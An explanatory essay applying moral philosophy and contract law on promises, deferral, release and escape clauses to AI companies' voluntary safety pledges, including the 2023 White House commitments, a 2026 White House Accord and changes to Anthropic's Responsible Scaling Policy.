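# Deferring or Escaping a Voluntary Commitment: When It Is Justified and When It Is Breach

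## What separates keeping, deferring, escaping and breaching a commitment?

A voluntary commitment is one that nobody could have demanded from the person or organisation making it, such as a promise to a friend. Companies and governments also make voluntary commitments, often in public and to no one in particular, and AI companies have made them about the safety of their models. Some who make these commitments later postpone or abandon them and say that circumstances required it. Moral philosophers have asked when that explanation is good enough, mainly by studying promises, which a promisor makes to a promisee, who can then claim performance. Contract law and international law have also developed tests for this. Here, "pledge" means any voluntary public commitment, whether or not it is a promise in the full sense.

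Take an invented AI company, Alder. It has pledged to publish an outside tester's report before it releases any model. It has set its next release for 1 June, and the tester cannot finish until 15 July. Alder has four courses open to it:

- hold the model back until the report is out;
- release on 1 June and publish the report when it arrives;
- withdraw the pledge and release on 1 June;
- release on 1 June and say nothing.

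Alder keeps the pledge only if it holds the model back. It then misses its own release date, but that date was not part of the pledge. (If Alder had also promised customers the model by 1 June, it could keep only one of the two promises.) Each of the other courses is a **departure**, meaning that Alder does not do what the main terms of its pledge require at the time they require it. The term does not imply that Alder acts wrongly.

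Publishing in July is a **deferral**, a departure that leaves the pledge in force and moves performance to a later time. The philosophers Riedener and Schwind give an example in *The Point of Promises*. Norah promises to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but someone takes it to the mountains and brings it back only on Sunday. Norah must still return it then, because Oscar still wants his book. In Alder's case, though, part of the pledge is permanently lost, because a report published in July cannot appear "before release". Users can still learn what the tester found.

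Withdrawing the pledge is an **escape**, a departure that permanently sets aside all or part of it. Releasing without comment is harder to classify, because outsiders cannot tell whether the report is late or will never come, and Alder may not have decided.

Anyone with the text of the pledge, the release date and the publication record can establish whether Alder deferred or escaped its commitment. Calling either one a **breach** requires a judgment that the pledge was binding and that nothing justified departing from it. A six-week deferral can therefore be a breach, while a permanent withdrawal can be blameless, for instance if everyone to whom Alder owed the report has agreed to do without it.

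**Defection** is a breach that the promisor commits for advantage while others keep their side or go on trusting. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, describes two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping with each other's harvest. But whoever gets help first gains nothing by returning it, so neither trusts the other and both lose their crops. A neighbour who accepted help on the first day and stayed at home on the second would be defecting. Alder would defect if it released on 1 June to win customers from a rival that was waiting for its own tester. The contemporary philosopher David Gauthier, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) summarises, held that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking one would bring a benefit. People with that disposition can reach agreements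 that are unavailable to anyone who breaks promises whenever they would benefit.

### Justification, excuse and weight

A justification shows that departing from a commitment was not wrong, while an excuse only lessens the blame for a departure that was wrong. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens, 2016) describes a parent who has promised to have lunch with a friend, but keeping the promise would leave a child waiting at school for a lift home. The parent is justified in driving to the school. If the parent instead misses lunch because of severe depression, Owens's example of an excuse, the friend still has a fair complaint, though it would be harsh to press it. Similarly, an honest mistake about the tester's timetable might excuse Alder, but it would not justify the release.

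A promise creates what philosophers call a *pro tanto* obligation, which has real weight but can give way to stronger reasons. That weight varies from promise to promise. In another example from Riedener and Schwind, Ethan promises to look after Felicity's horse while she is away or, in a second version, only her pot of thyme. If Ethan's own child falls ill, he may let the thyme dry out, but he should still find someone to feed the horse.

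An outweighed obligation does not simply disappear. Owens follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw no contradiction in saying that someone has an obligation to do something and yet is right not to do it. Owens concludes that a promisor can be fully justified in not performing and still wrong the promisee, who can then forgive the wrong. (Owens uses "breach" for any failure to do what a binding promise requires, so a breach in this sense can be justified.) The claim is contested, but it helps explain why most people think the parent who skipped lunch for good reason should at least have telephoned. A residual duty is what a promisor still owes after a justified departure, whether notice, explanation or repair.

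### Promises, predictions, intentions, goals and policies

None of this applies unless there is a promise, or something close to one. Alder could have spoken about outside reports in several ways, and a missing report on 1 June would mean something different in each case.

| What Alder publishes | What it is | What the missing report means |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside reports will probably appear before our releases." | Prediction | Alder forecast badly |
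| "We intend to publish a report before each release." | Statement of intention | Alder changed its mind, or never had the intention |
| "We aim to publish a report before each release." | Goal | Alder fell short, and perhaps did not try |
| "Our policy is to publish a report before each release." | Policy | Alder broke its own rule, or changed it |
| "We will publish a report before each release. Hold us to it." | Promise | Alder did not do what it owed to someone |

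Hume held that a resolution by itself never imposes an obligation, and even later writers who disagree with him about nearly everything else accept this. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) imagines a world in which people can tell each other their intentions but cannot promise. Every statement of intention there would carry an unspoken reminder that the speaker is not bound.

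*Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) describes a case of reassurance that falls just short of a promise. Jacob's country is at war, and his father fears that he will enlist. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he explains why he doesn't want to, citing the conduct of the war, his bad shins, a new love and their shared pacifism. His father is reassured. Then the romance ends, a friend dies in battle, Jacob finds boots that protect his legs, and he prepares to enlist. He may have reasons to spare his father pain, but in Lewinsohn's judgement he does not owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had given his word.

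Company policies are hard to classify. A policy is a standing rule that an organisation sets for itself and can ordinarily change, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore the rule while it is in force. An AI company's safety framework, which is a published statement of the safeguards it will have in place when its models reach given levels of dangerous capability, has the form of a policy. It may also be a promise, depending on what the company has led outsiders to understand by it.

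The label on a statement does not settle whether it is a commitment. Lewinsohn notes that people can promise with a bare "I will" in the right setting, and that it is often uncertain whether someone has promised. Hume observed that a man is no less bound by his word because he secretly meant something else by it, although he is not bound by an obvious joke. This helps with companies, because it may be impossible to say what "the company" privately intended, but one can look at what it put its name to and how a reasonable reader would take it.

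A speaker can have obligations without making a promise. Scanlon, the American moral philosopher who developed the assurance account of promising, also proposed principles for people who raise expectations without promising. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, these principles let the speaker either warn the other party in time or compensate them for the loss. Only a promise requires the speaker to do what they said they would do. So if Alder had only announced a goal, and knew that hospitals were planning around the report, it would owe them a warning but not the report.

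### Three accounts of why promises bind

Why a promise binds has a bearing on when it stops binding, and philosophers disagree about the first.

On the **social practice account**, promising is like a game with rules, and a promise is a move in it. Hume argued that nobody can create an obligation by willing one, and that people without a convention of promising could not even understand a promise. He thought people found it useful to have a form of words by which a speaker accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if they fail to perform. Self-interest is the first motive for keeping such promises, and a moral sentiment joins it later. The political philosopher John Rawls appealed to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the central rule of the practice on this view: whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing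 conditions hold. Anyone who has voluntarily taken the benefits of a just practice must follow its rules, so a person who enjoys the trust that promising brings and then doesn't perform is free-riding on everyone who does.

On this account, a promise stops binding when the rules of the practice provide for it. Rawls did not specify the excusing conditions in detail, but the promise must be voluntary and deliberate, and the practice must be just. The rule does not require reliance, meaning that someone has acted on the expectation that the promise will be kept and will be worse off if it is not. Alder would therefore have to publish its report even if nobody had planned around it.

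The account has trouble with isolated cases. Liberman (2020) describes a traveller who talks the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to repay them and vanishes. Self-interest gives this traveller no reason to pay. In Woods's *The Normative Force of Promising*, someone promises a dying person to water an ugly plant, nobody else knows, and the plant withers. This does not harm the practice of promising, yet the promisor seems to have failed to do something there was reason to do. Woods directs the case at an admittedly simplified version of Hume. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, reports Scanlon's more basic objection that breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, which a duty to support a useful institution does not capture. In Alder's case, the account explains well why other companies may object, since their own pledges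 will earn less trust, but it is weaker at explaining what any one person Alder let down can complain of.

The **assurance account** starts from that person. Scanlon's Principle F, which Lewinsohn quotes in full, has six conditions. With A as promisor and B as promisee, they come to this:

1. By choice and on purpose, A gets B to expect X from A unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of it.
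3. A is trying to make B sure, and has good reason to think the attempt has worked.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.

A must then do X, unless B consents to A not doing it or A has some special justification. The last three conditions ensure that neither side has to guess about the other.

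Scanlon deliberately left reliance off the list. In the case of the guilty secret, which Shiffrin retells, Harold gets a friend to promise not to mention an embarrassing incident from Harold's past. Harold would have behaved the same way without the promise, but it still binds the friend because Harold wanted assurance and got it. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a related view that makes reliance essential, treating a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view requires the promisee to suffer some loss or harm before there is a wrong.

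On Scanlon's account, a promise stops binding when the promisee consents or a special justification applies. Lewinsohn lists the kinds Scanlon named: immoral promises, emergencies, threats, cases where performance would harm the promisee, and cases of permission. The account also implies that a promise that assured nobody never bound as a promise. Scanlon accepted this for the "profligate pal", a friend who has broken so many promises that the lender no longer expects repayment. Scanlon said the pal should repay, but out of gratitude. Shiffrin finds that unconvincing because the lender made a loan, not a gift, takes the promise to be sincere, and regards the pal as bound, however unlikely repayment is. If earlier breaches could weaken later promises, people with a bad record would have no way to show that they had reformed. The objection is even stronger for companies. If Alder had broken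 three earlier pledges, so that nobody believed the fourth, it would be odd to conclude that the fourth bound it less than it would bind an honest competitor.

Two further objections concern the account's foundations. The first is that the account is circular: B expects performance because A is obliged, and A is obliged because B expects performance. Scanlon's answer, as Thomsen explains it, starts from a separate wrong, trying to mislead someone about one's intentions. A promisor who takes that wrong seriously would not declare an intention they lacked, so B has grounds for confidence before any promissory obligation exists. The second objection is that Jacob seems to meet all six conditions, yet he promised nothing. If Lewinsohn is right about him, a company does not promise the public anything merely by reassuring it.

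On the **normative power account**, a promise creates the obligation directly. The promisor only has to communicate the intention of, in Owens's words, "hereby undertaking an obligation". Hume compared this to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into flesh. Shiffrin replies that people do the same thing every day when they consent. A patient who agrees to an examination makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault, merely by expressing a will to permit it, and hardly anyone finds that mysterious.

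Supporters of the account differ over why people have the power. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grounded it in the control it gives people over their lives, since those who can bind themselves can cooperate. Owens grounds it in an interest in authority, because people often want the right to decide what another person will do, apart from any wish to predict it. Shiffrin argues that without it, friends and partners could not deal with each other decently and as equals. Raz added that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. The same caution applies to Owens's and Shiffrin's explanations, so an argument from friendship does not apply to Alder as it stands.

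A promise of this kind binds whether or not anyone believed it or relied on it, and it ends when the promisee gives up the claim, which is called release. It also limits the reasons on which the promisor may act. Riedener and Schwind explain that Raz treated such an obligation as a protected reason, which is a reason to perform joined to an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain considerations against performing. Owens gives the example of a promise to go on holiday with a friend. If the promisor suffers an injury serious enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds and staying at home does not wrong the friend. If the injury is slight and a more attractive holiday elsewhere decides the matter, it may still be best, all things considered, not to go. But the promisor then wrongs the friend, because the promise excluded the appeal of other holidays as a reason not to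 go. If Alder found that an older model had a dangerous fault which only the new one repairs, this would be like the serious injury. The revenue from a June release is like the better holiday, because the promise excludes it as a reason for not performing.

Riedener and Schwind describe one way a promise can lapse that fits all three accounts. In their view, a promise has a point, which is the reason the promisor gives for keeping it. That reason must concern the promisee, and the promise can lapse when the reason no longer holds. Leo promises his model of HMS *Beagle* to Karen, who collects wooden ships. She then loses interest, sells her collection and wants the *Beagle* for firewood, so Leo no longer owes it to her. Nothing comparable has happened in Alder's case, because the people who will use the model in June still have the same reason to want the tester's findings.

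The defence that nobody was counting on the pledge succeeds only on Thomson's version, where the wrong depends on loss. On the other accounts, Alder would need to show that the practice has an exception for its case, that Alder never assured anyone, or that those with a claim have given it up.

### The order of inquiry

A judgement on a departure has to answer several questions, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

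1. **What did the promisor pledge, and to whom?** If Alder only stated a goal, it had no promise to breach, though it may have owed a warning.
2. **What do the terms allow?** An exception for late testers would permit the June release, and Alder would need no further defence.
3. **Have circumstances ended the obligation?** Promises can carry tacit conditions, limits that nobody stated, and a tester's six-week delay may or may not fall under one.
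4. **Do other reasons outweigh it?** This arises only if the pledge still binds. The dangerous fault in the older model belongs here, and the lost revenue has to show that it may count at all.
5. **How did the promisor carry out the departure?** Even with good reason to release in June, Alder can do wrong by hiding that the report is missing, or by letting July pass without publishing it.
6. **Who decided, and why?** The person who approved the release may have had no authority to suspend the pledge. Or Alder may have given safety as its reason when it was after a rival's customers, in which case the release could prove to be a defection.

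## To whom is a public pledge owed, and who can release the promisor?

If Felicity tells Ethan that her sister will look after the horse, she releases him from his promise to do it, and he needs no excuse and has nothing to make up for. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a promise gives the promisee "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in one matter. Felicity can choose not to use that authority, but Ethan and his wife don't have it, so neither of them can release him.

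A release must be expressed, so Ethan cannot infer one from Felicity's silence. She must also know the relevant facts and be free to refuse. If Ethan gets her agreement by pretending to be ill, he still owes her his help. And she must agree before the horse goes hungry, because afterwards she can only forgive him. A promisee can also give up part of a claim. If Oscar told Norah that Sunday would do for the book, her deferral would be blameless.

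Alder promised its tester's report to the public, which cannot agree to a delay as a single recipient could. If Alder had promised the report to one hospital, the hospital could look at the interim findings and agree by email to wait until 15 July, and that might settle the matter.

A promise to many people can be a separate promise to each person or a single promise to the group. A host who promises each of forty guests a taxi home has made forty promises, and each guest can release the host from one of them. A mayor who promises a town a bridge has made one promise to the whole town. A single resident cannot release the mayor from it, though the town council perhaps can. Alder's pledge is like the mayor's, because a model is either on the market or it isn't. But the people whom an AI model affects live in many countries and have no council that could release Alder on their behalf.

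### Four candidates for the promisee

In a July 2023 White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration announced that it had "secured" pledges from seven companies. If that made the government the promisee, one official could release all seven. Hart's essay describes a parallel case, in which a man promises a friend to look after the friend's aged mother while the friend is away. The mother benefits, but in Hart's view the man owes the promise to the friend, who can therefore waive it.

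The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a government normally asks on behalf of the people it represents, and someone who holds a claim for others may not give it away as if it were their own. American contract law also protects the person in the mother's position. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, the original parties can no longer cancel her benefit once she has justifiably relied on the promise, sued on it, or accepted it at the request of one of them. A change of government doesn't release the company either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the companies' commitments. A government can, however, waive whatever the company promised to the government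 itself, such as confidential briefings.

**Employees and investors who relied on the pledge.** An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Alder publishes outside tests has her own claim, and only she can waive it unless she agreed to be bound by her colleagues' vote. Shareholders accept majority rule over much of a company's business when they buy shares, so a vote may settle the matter among them, but not for the engineer, and still less for strangers. Investors are also poorly placed to excuse a departure they will profit from.

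**People exposed to the risk.** A safety pledge exists for their sake, so they have the best case for being its promisees. But many of them have never heard of it, and on some accounts of promising, a person who never received an assurance has no promissory claim. They would still have a complaint if Alder endangered them recklessly, because the duty not to do that does not depend on a promise. Those who heard the pledge, and whom Alder meant to reassure, have a promissory claim as well. Each exposed person can accept a risk to themselves, as a volunteer tester does, but cannot accept it for a neighbour. If everyone has to agree, release is practically impossible.

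Alder might say that it owed the pledge to nobody, because the pledge was only a rule it had set for itself. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a person bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. His argument fits a private resolution, but not a company that published its rule so that other people would trust it and told them "Hold us to it."

A public pledge can be owed to several groups at once, and consent from one leaves the claims of the others in place. A company that says "the government was content" or "our shareholders approved" has therefore addressed only that group's claim. This makes public pledges stricter than private ones in one respect, since no one is available to release the promisor from the whole pledge. But an obligation can also end in other ways, and a company that wants the option of release can say at the outset who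 may grant it.

### Vows, dispensation and commutation

Religious thinkers had to deal with commitments from which no human promisee could release the promisor. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treated a vow as a promise made to God. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he held that a vow requires deliberation, a purpose of the will and a promise (*Summa Theologiae*, second part of the second part, question 88). Later in the same question he asked who can lift a vow.

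Aquinas compared a vow to a law, since a person who makes a vow lays down a kind of law for himself. Lawmakers aim at what is good in most cases, but a law sometimes does harm in a particular case, so somebody must have the power to set it aside there. Similarly, what a person vowed may turn out to be bad, useless, or an obstacle to a greater good. If the authority that decides such cases lifts the vow outright, it grants a **dispensation**. If it imposes something else instead, it grants a **commutation**, which Aquinas considered the lesser step.

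Aquinas held that only a church superior can release someone from a vow, because the superior stands in God's place and can determine what God would accept. He allowed a possible exception where the thing vowed is clearly unlawful and the person cannot reach a superior. Superiors also need a good reason to grant a release. The Catholic Church's 1983 *Code of Canon Law* leaves a little more to the individual. Someone who has made a private vow may replace the promised work with an equal or better one, but needs an authority's permission to replace it with a lesser one.

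Alder could attempt something like a commutation by having two other qualified testers examine the model in May, with both reports published before 1 June. The same people would get much the same protection, perhaps more, and Alder would have a far better case than if it withdrew the pledge outright. But Alder would still be judging for itself whether the substitute was good enough, and Aquinas's reason for distrusting such judgments applies at least as much to a company with a release date as to a weary pilgrim.

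The authority to release a company from a public pledge is harder to find. Aquinas's superior could speak for the promisee because the person making the vow belonged to a church that accepted this arrangement. The public has given no such power to a testing firm or a trade association, and certainly not to Alder's own board. A legislature has the best claim to it, but only for its own citizens. An independent body that the company named in advance could lift the pledge on the company's published terms. Its decision would have less authority than a release by the public, but much more than the company's own opinion.

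### Joint commitments

When several companies sign one document, they may also owe something to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists joint commitment views as one of the main types of theory of promising, and Margaret Gilbert is their best-known defender. In "Walking Together" (1990), she considers two people out for a walk together. If one turns off without a word, the other may fairly object, which a stranger who merely happened to be walking alongside could not do.

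Gilbert explains the difference by joint commitment. People form one when each openly shows that they are ready to be committed, together with the other, to doing something as a body, and both know this. A person who has merely decided to go for a walk can end that commitment by changing their mind, but the parties to a joint commitment made it together and can only rescind it together, unless they have a special understanding. Until then, each may demand that the others conform and may rebuke anyone who does not.

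A company that has jointly committed itself with five others therefore cannot release itself by announcing its withdrawal. But if Gilbert's view were the whole story, all six could agree to drop the commitment and nobody would have grounds for complaint. That is a problem for safety pledges, because the signatories share an interest in being released and the people at risk have no say. Gilbert's view is better understood as an account of what the signatories owe one another, which adds to what each owes outsiders. She also holds that an agreement made under coercion can jointly commit people, so an obligation in her sense does not by itself settle what someone ought to do, all things considered.

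### Reliance and aspiration in law

Courts have traditionally enforced a promise only if the promisee gave something in return for it, which rules out most pledges to the public. **Promissory estoppel** is an exception. Section 90 of the *Restatement* makes a promise binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected the promisee or a third person to act on it, that person did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Courts may limit the remedy, for example to what that person lost.

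In 1947 the board of Pfeiffer Co. resolved to pay Anna Feinberg, a long-serving employee, $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired about eighteen months later. In 1956 the company, under a new president, decided that the pension was a gift and halved it. In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a Missouri appeals court held the company to the full amount because she had given up a paid job in reliance on the promise. English courts, however, have generally accepted this kind of argument, known as promissory estoppel, as a defence but not as a ground for suing since *Combe v Combe* (1951).

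The engineer who took a lower salary to work at Alder could argue, as Feinberg did, that they relied on a promise. Someone who read Alder's pledge and changed nothing could not make that argument, even if the untested model later harmed them. Promissory estoppel protects only people who acted in reliance on a promise, so it often leaves out the people at risk.

Wal-Mart's contracts with its suppliers included a code of conduct on pay and working conditions. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at the suppliers' factories argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor the factories for the workers' benefit. A US federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised to use it.

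Much also depends on whether a statement is specific or **aspirational**, meaning that it expresses an ideal without saying what will happen. In 2017 the same appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's code of ethics. The judges regarded such a code as inherently aspirational, so publishing one does not amount to claiming that everyone obeys it. Massey Energy, a coal company, had instead advertised something that can be checked, a low accident rate, which it presented as a product of its safety programme. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and in 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let a shareholders' suit proceed.

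Both suits were about whether investors were misled. A company that sincerely makes a pledge and later abandons it may have misled nobody, so this branch of law is better suited to insincere pledges than to broken ones. The line between specific and aspirational statements also isn't fixed. Earth Island Institute, a non-profit organisation, sued Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C., under a consumer protection statute that lets such groups sue on the public's behalf. A lower court dismissed the case because the company's environmental statements were aspirational. In 2024 the D.C. Court of Appeals revived it because even aspirational statements can mislead an ordinary consumer about what a company is doing.

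The distinction also matters morally because people can tell from "We will publish the report before release" what they may count on, but not from "safety is our highest priority." But a company that uses vague words hoping people will hear a firm promise has little ground to complain when they hold it to one.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have four layers of control:

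- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism. The lack of a penalty affects what happens after a breach, but not whether there was an obligation. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can place others under an obligation by describing them as obliged. The text the companies signed is better evidence, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it.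 The document ends with the statement that, whether or not the law requires these controls, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than a goal or a forecast. An executive who disagreed with the President's description also had good reason to correct it, since the public was likely to believe it.

It is less clear to whom the companies owe this. Trump convened the meeting and also signed the document. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as saying, "I signed it as president." He could be a promisee, a fellow party or little more than a witness. If he told one of the companies in January that it did not need an auditor, he could hardly complain afterwards that it had none. But the signatories also wrote that each company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers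 and the public", and customers and the public would not have released the company. The President is not pressing their claim very hard. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies "have to self-police".

The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The title alone does not make it a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Each company can set up the four layers by itself, and the signatories wrote that every company is responsible for its own technology, which reads more like six parallel pledges. But they also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which they can only do together. On Gilbert's analysis, which fits well here, a company that stopped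 attending without the others' agreement would wrong them, whatever it owed to the public.

### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

The Accord had a predecessor in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues examined whether all sixteen had done what they said. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "External red-teaming", which means having outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. They then searched what each company had itself made public by the end of 2024, and scored each indicator 1 if they found enough evidence that the company had done it and 0 if they did not. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

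The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%.

Results varied even more between commitments. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to copy a model. Eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is arithmetically possible, since the other five companies met at most two of the three indicators. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with 92%, but half of them made no such models, so they could hardly fail. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, which had asked for the pledges.

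A 0 does not necessarily mean a breach, because for most of the commitments the companies had promised to act but not to publish proof that they had. A company might guard its weights carefully and, for sensible reasons, not explain how. But under the commitment to report publicly on models, a missing report is itself a departure if the company had a model to which the commitment applied. Whether it did was open to dispute, because the July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

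Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. The companies had agreed, for instance, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without defining how much power was enough. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all pairs, partly because of such vagueness. Wang and colleagues scored leniently. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So a score of 1 does not prove that a company kept its word either. The researchers also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They recommend that future pledges specify what would count as evidence of completion, and suggest that companies report within six months on what they have done.

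The public suffers most from this arrangement. It has the strongest claim to have the pledge kept, but it is the least able to check, because it depends on what the company chooses to publish. A government, by contrast, knows whether anyone has briefed it, and an employee can often see whether a safety team has any power.

The Accord's signatories have since made their pledge easier to check in some respects by accepting dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was one of the six.

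| Date | What each company agreed to do | Could an outsider detect a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company cannot or will not name one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because an announcement is public |
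| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying | Hardly, because a company that misses the date may still have aimed to meet it |

The word "aim" makes the last item a goal rather than a promise, and it comes from the White House's own statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment to hire an auditor is the firmest of the five, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore hire one on 30 December and wait two years for the findings without missing a deadline.

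## May a promisor reserve a right to revise the pledge?

The companies that signed the Accord kept some freedom by choosing weak words such as "aim". A promisor can keep much more by reserving the right to change its pledge, even a strongly worded one. Suppose Alder had written, beneath its pledge to publish an outside report before each release, "We may update this policy from time to time." In May, when the tester falls behind, Alder deletes the pledge and posts the revised policy on its website. It then releases its model on 1 June without breaking any rule still in force.

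In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a sovereign need not obey the law of the land because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone bound only to himself is not bound. This argument does not apply to an ordinary published pledge, but it seems to apply when the promisor reserves a right to revise. Everyone who relied on Alder's pledge could also read the sentence about updates, so Alder can reply that they relied on something it was free to withdraw.

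### Illusory promises and escape clauses

A seller who says "I will sell you my car on Friday unless I change my mind" has promised nothing. American lawyers call this an **illusory promise**, and it cannot support a contract. Under section 77 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise does not count as consideration (what each side gives in return) if the promisor keeps a choice between two courses and one of them would give the other side nothing. The section makes an exception where events may rule out that option before the promisor chooses.

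Suppose the seller says instead, "I will sell you my car on Friday unless my sister wants it." This promise is narrower than an unconditional one, but the seller must still sell if the sister doesn't want the car. The condition is an **escape clause**, a stated term that lets the promisor suspend or end the pledge if a described event occurs. The buyer knows the risk from the start and can ask the sister afterwards whether she wanted the car.

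Many reserved rights fall between the two. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants whose leases satisfied him. The owner backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could simply declare himself dissatisfied. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. He could refuse the land because the leases were poor, but not because he had found a cheaper plot.

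Courts have drawn a similar line for powers to amend. The gym chain 24 Hour Fitness required employees to arbitrate disputes privately, under a handbook it could change at any time. In 2012 a US federal appeals court held the company's promise to arbitrate illusory, because the company could change the rules even for a dispute that had already begun. Ten years earlier the Supreme Court of Texas had upheld a similar programme at Halliburton, an oil services company. Halliburton could also amend its programme, but not for disputes it already knew about, and it had to give ten days' notice before ending it.

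*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) comes closest to the case of a company's safety policy. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy as long as no material change affected its business plan. It later ended the policy to compete more effectively. A narrow majority of the California court held that it could do so even if no such change had occurred. Under the ruling, a company may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and leaves intact any benefits that employees have already earned. Pacific Bell had announced the end of its policy months in advance.

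These courts were deciding only whether there was a contract to enforce, but their test also applies to moral obligation. A pledge gives people something to count on only if the promisor would sometimes have to keep it when it would rather not. If Alder can delete its pledge on any day, for any reason and without warning, it never has to. The policy still applies until Alder changes it, and the embarrassment of a public change may give Alder a motive to keep the pledge, but nobody gains a right to insist that it does.

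### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and OpenAI was among the earliest.

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put in place stricter protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the central sentence of the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever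 it could not comply with the procedures for the relevant level.

The 2023 policy also contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund quote it as allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is imminent and AI would help prevent it. Hardly any ordinary business difficulty could meet that description.

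The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation. One careless competitor was enough to trigger this clause, which is not a remote possibility in a fast-moving industry. It was still a real escape clause, though, because it described the triggering event and attached a duty.

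On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it had also missed the letter of the first version in a few small ways. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the new version extended the evaluation interval from three months to six. Loosening a deadline just after missing it looks bad, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse and justified the change by saying that the short interval led to hurried tests.

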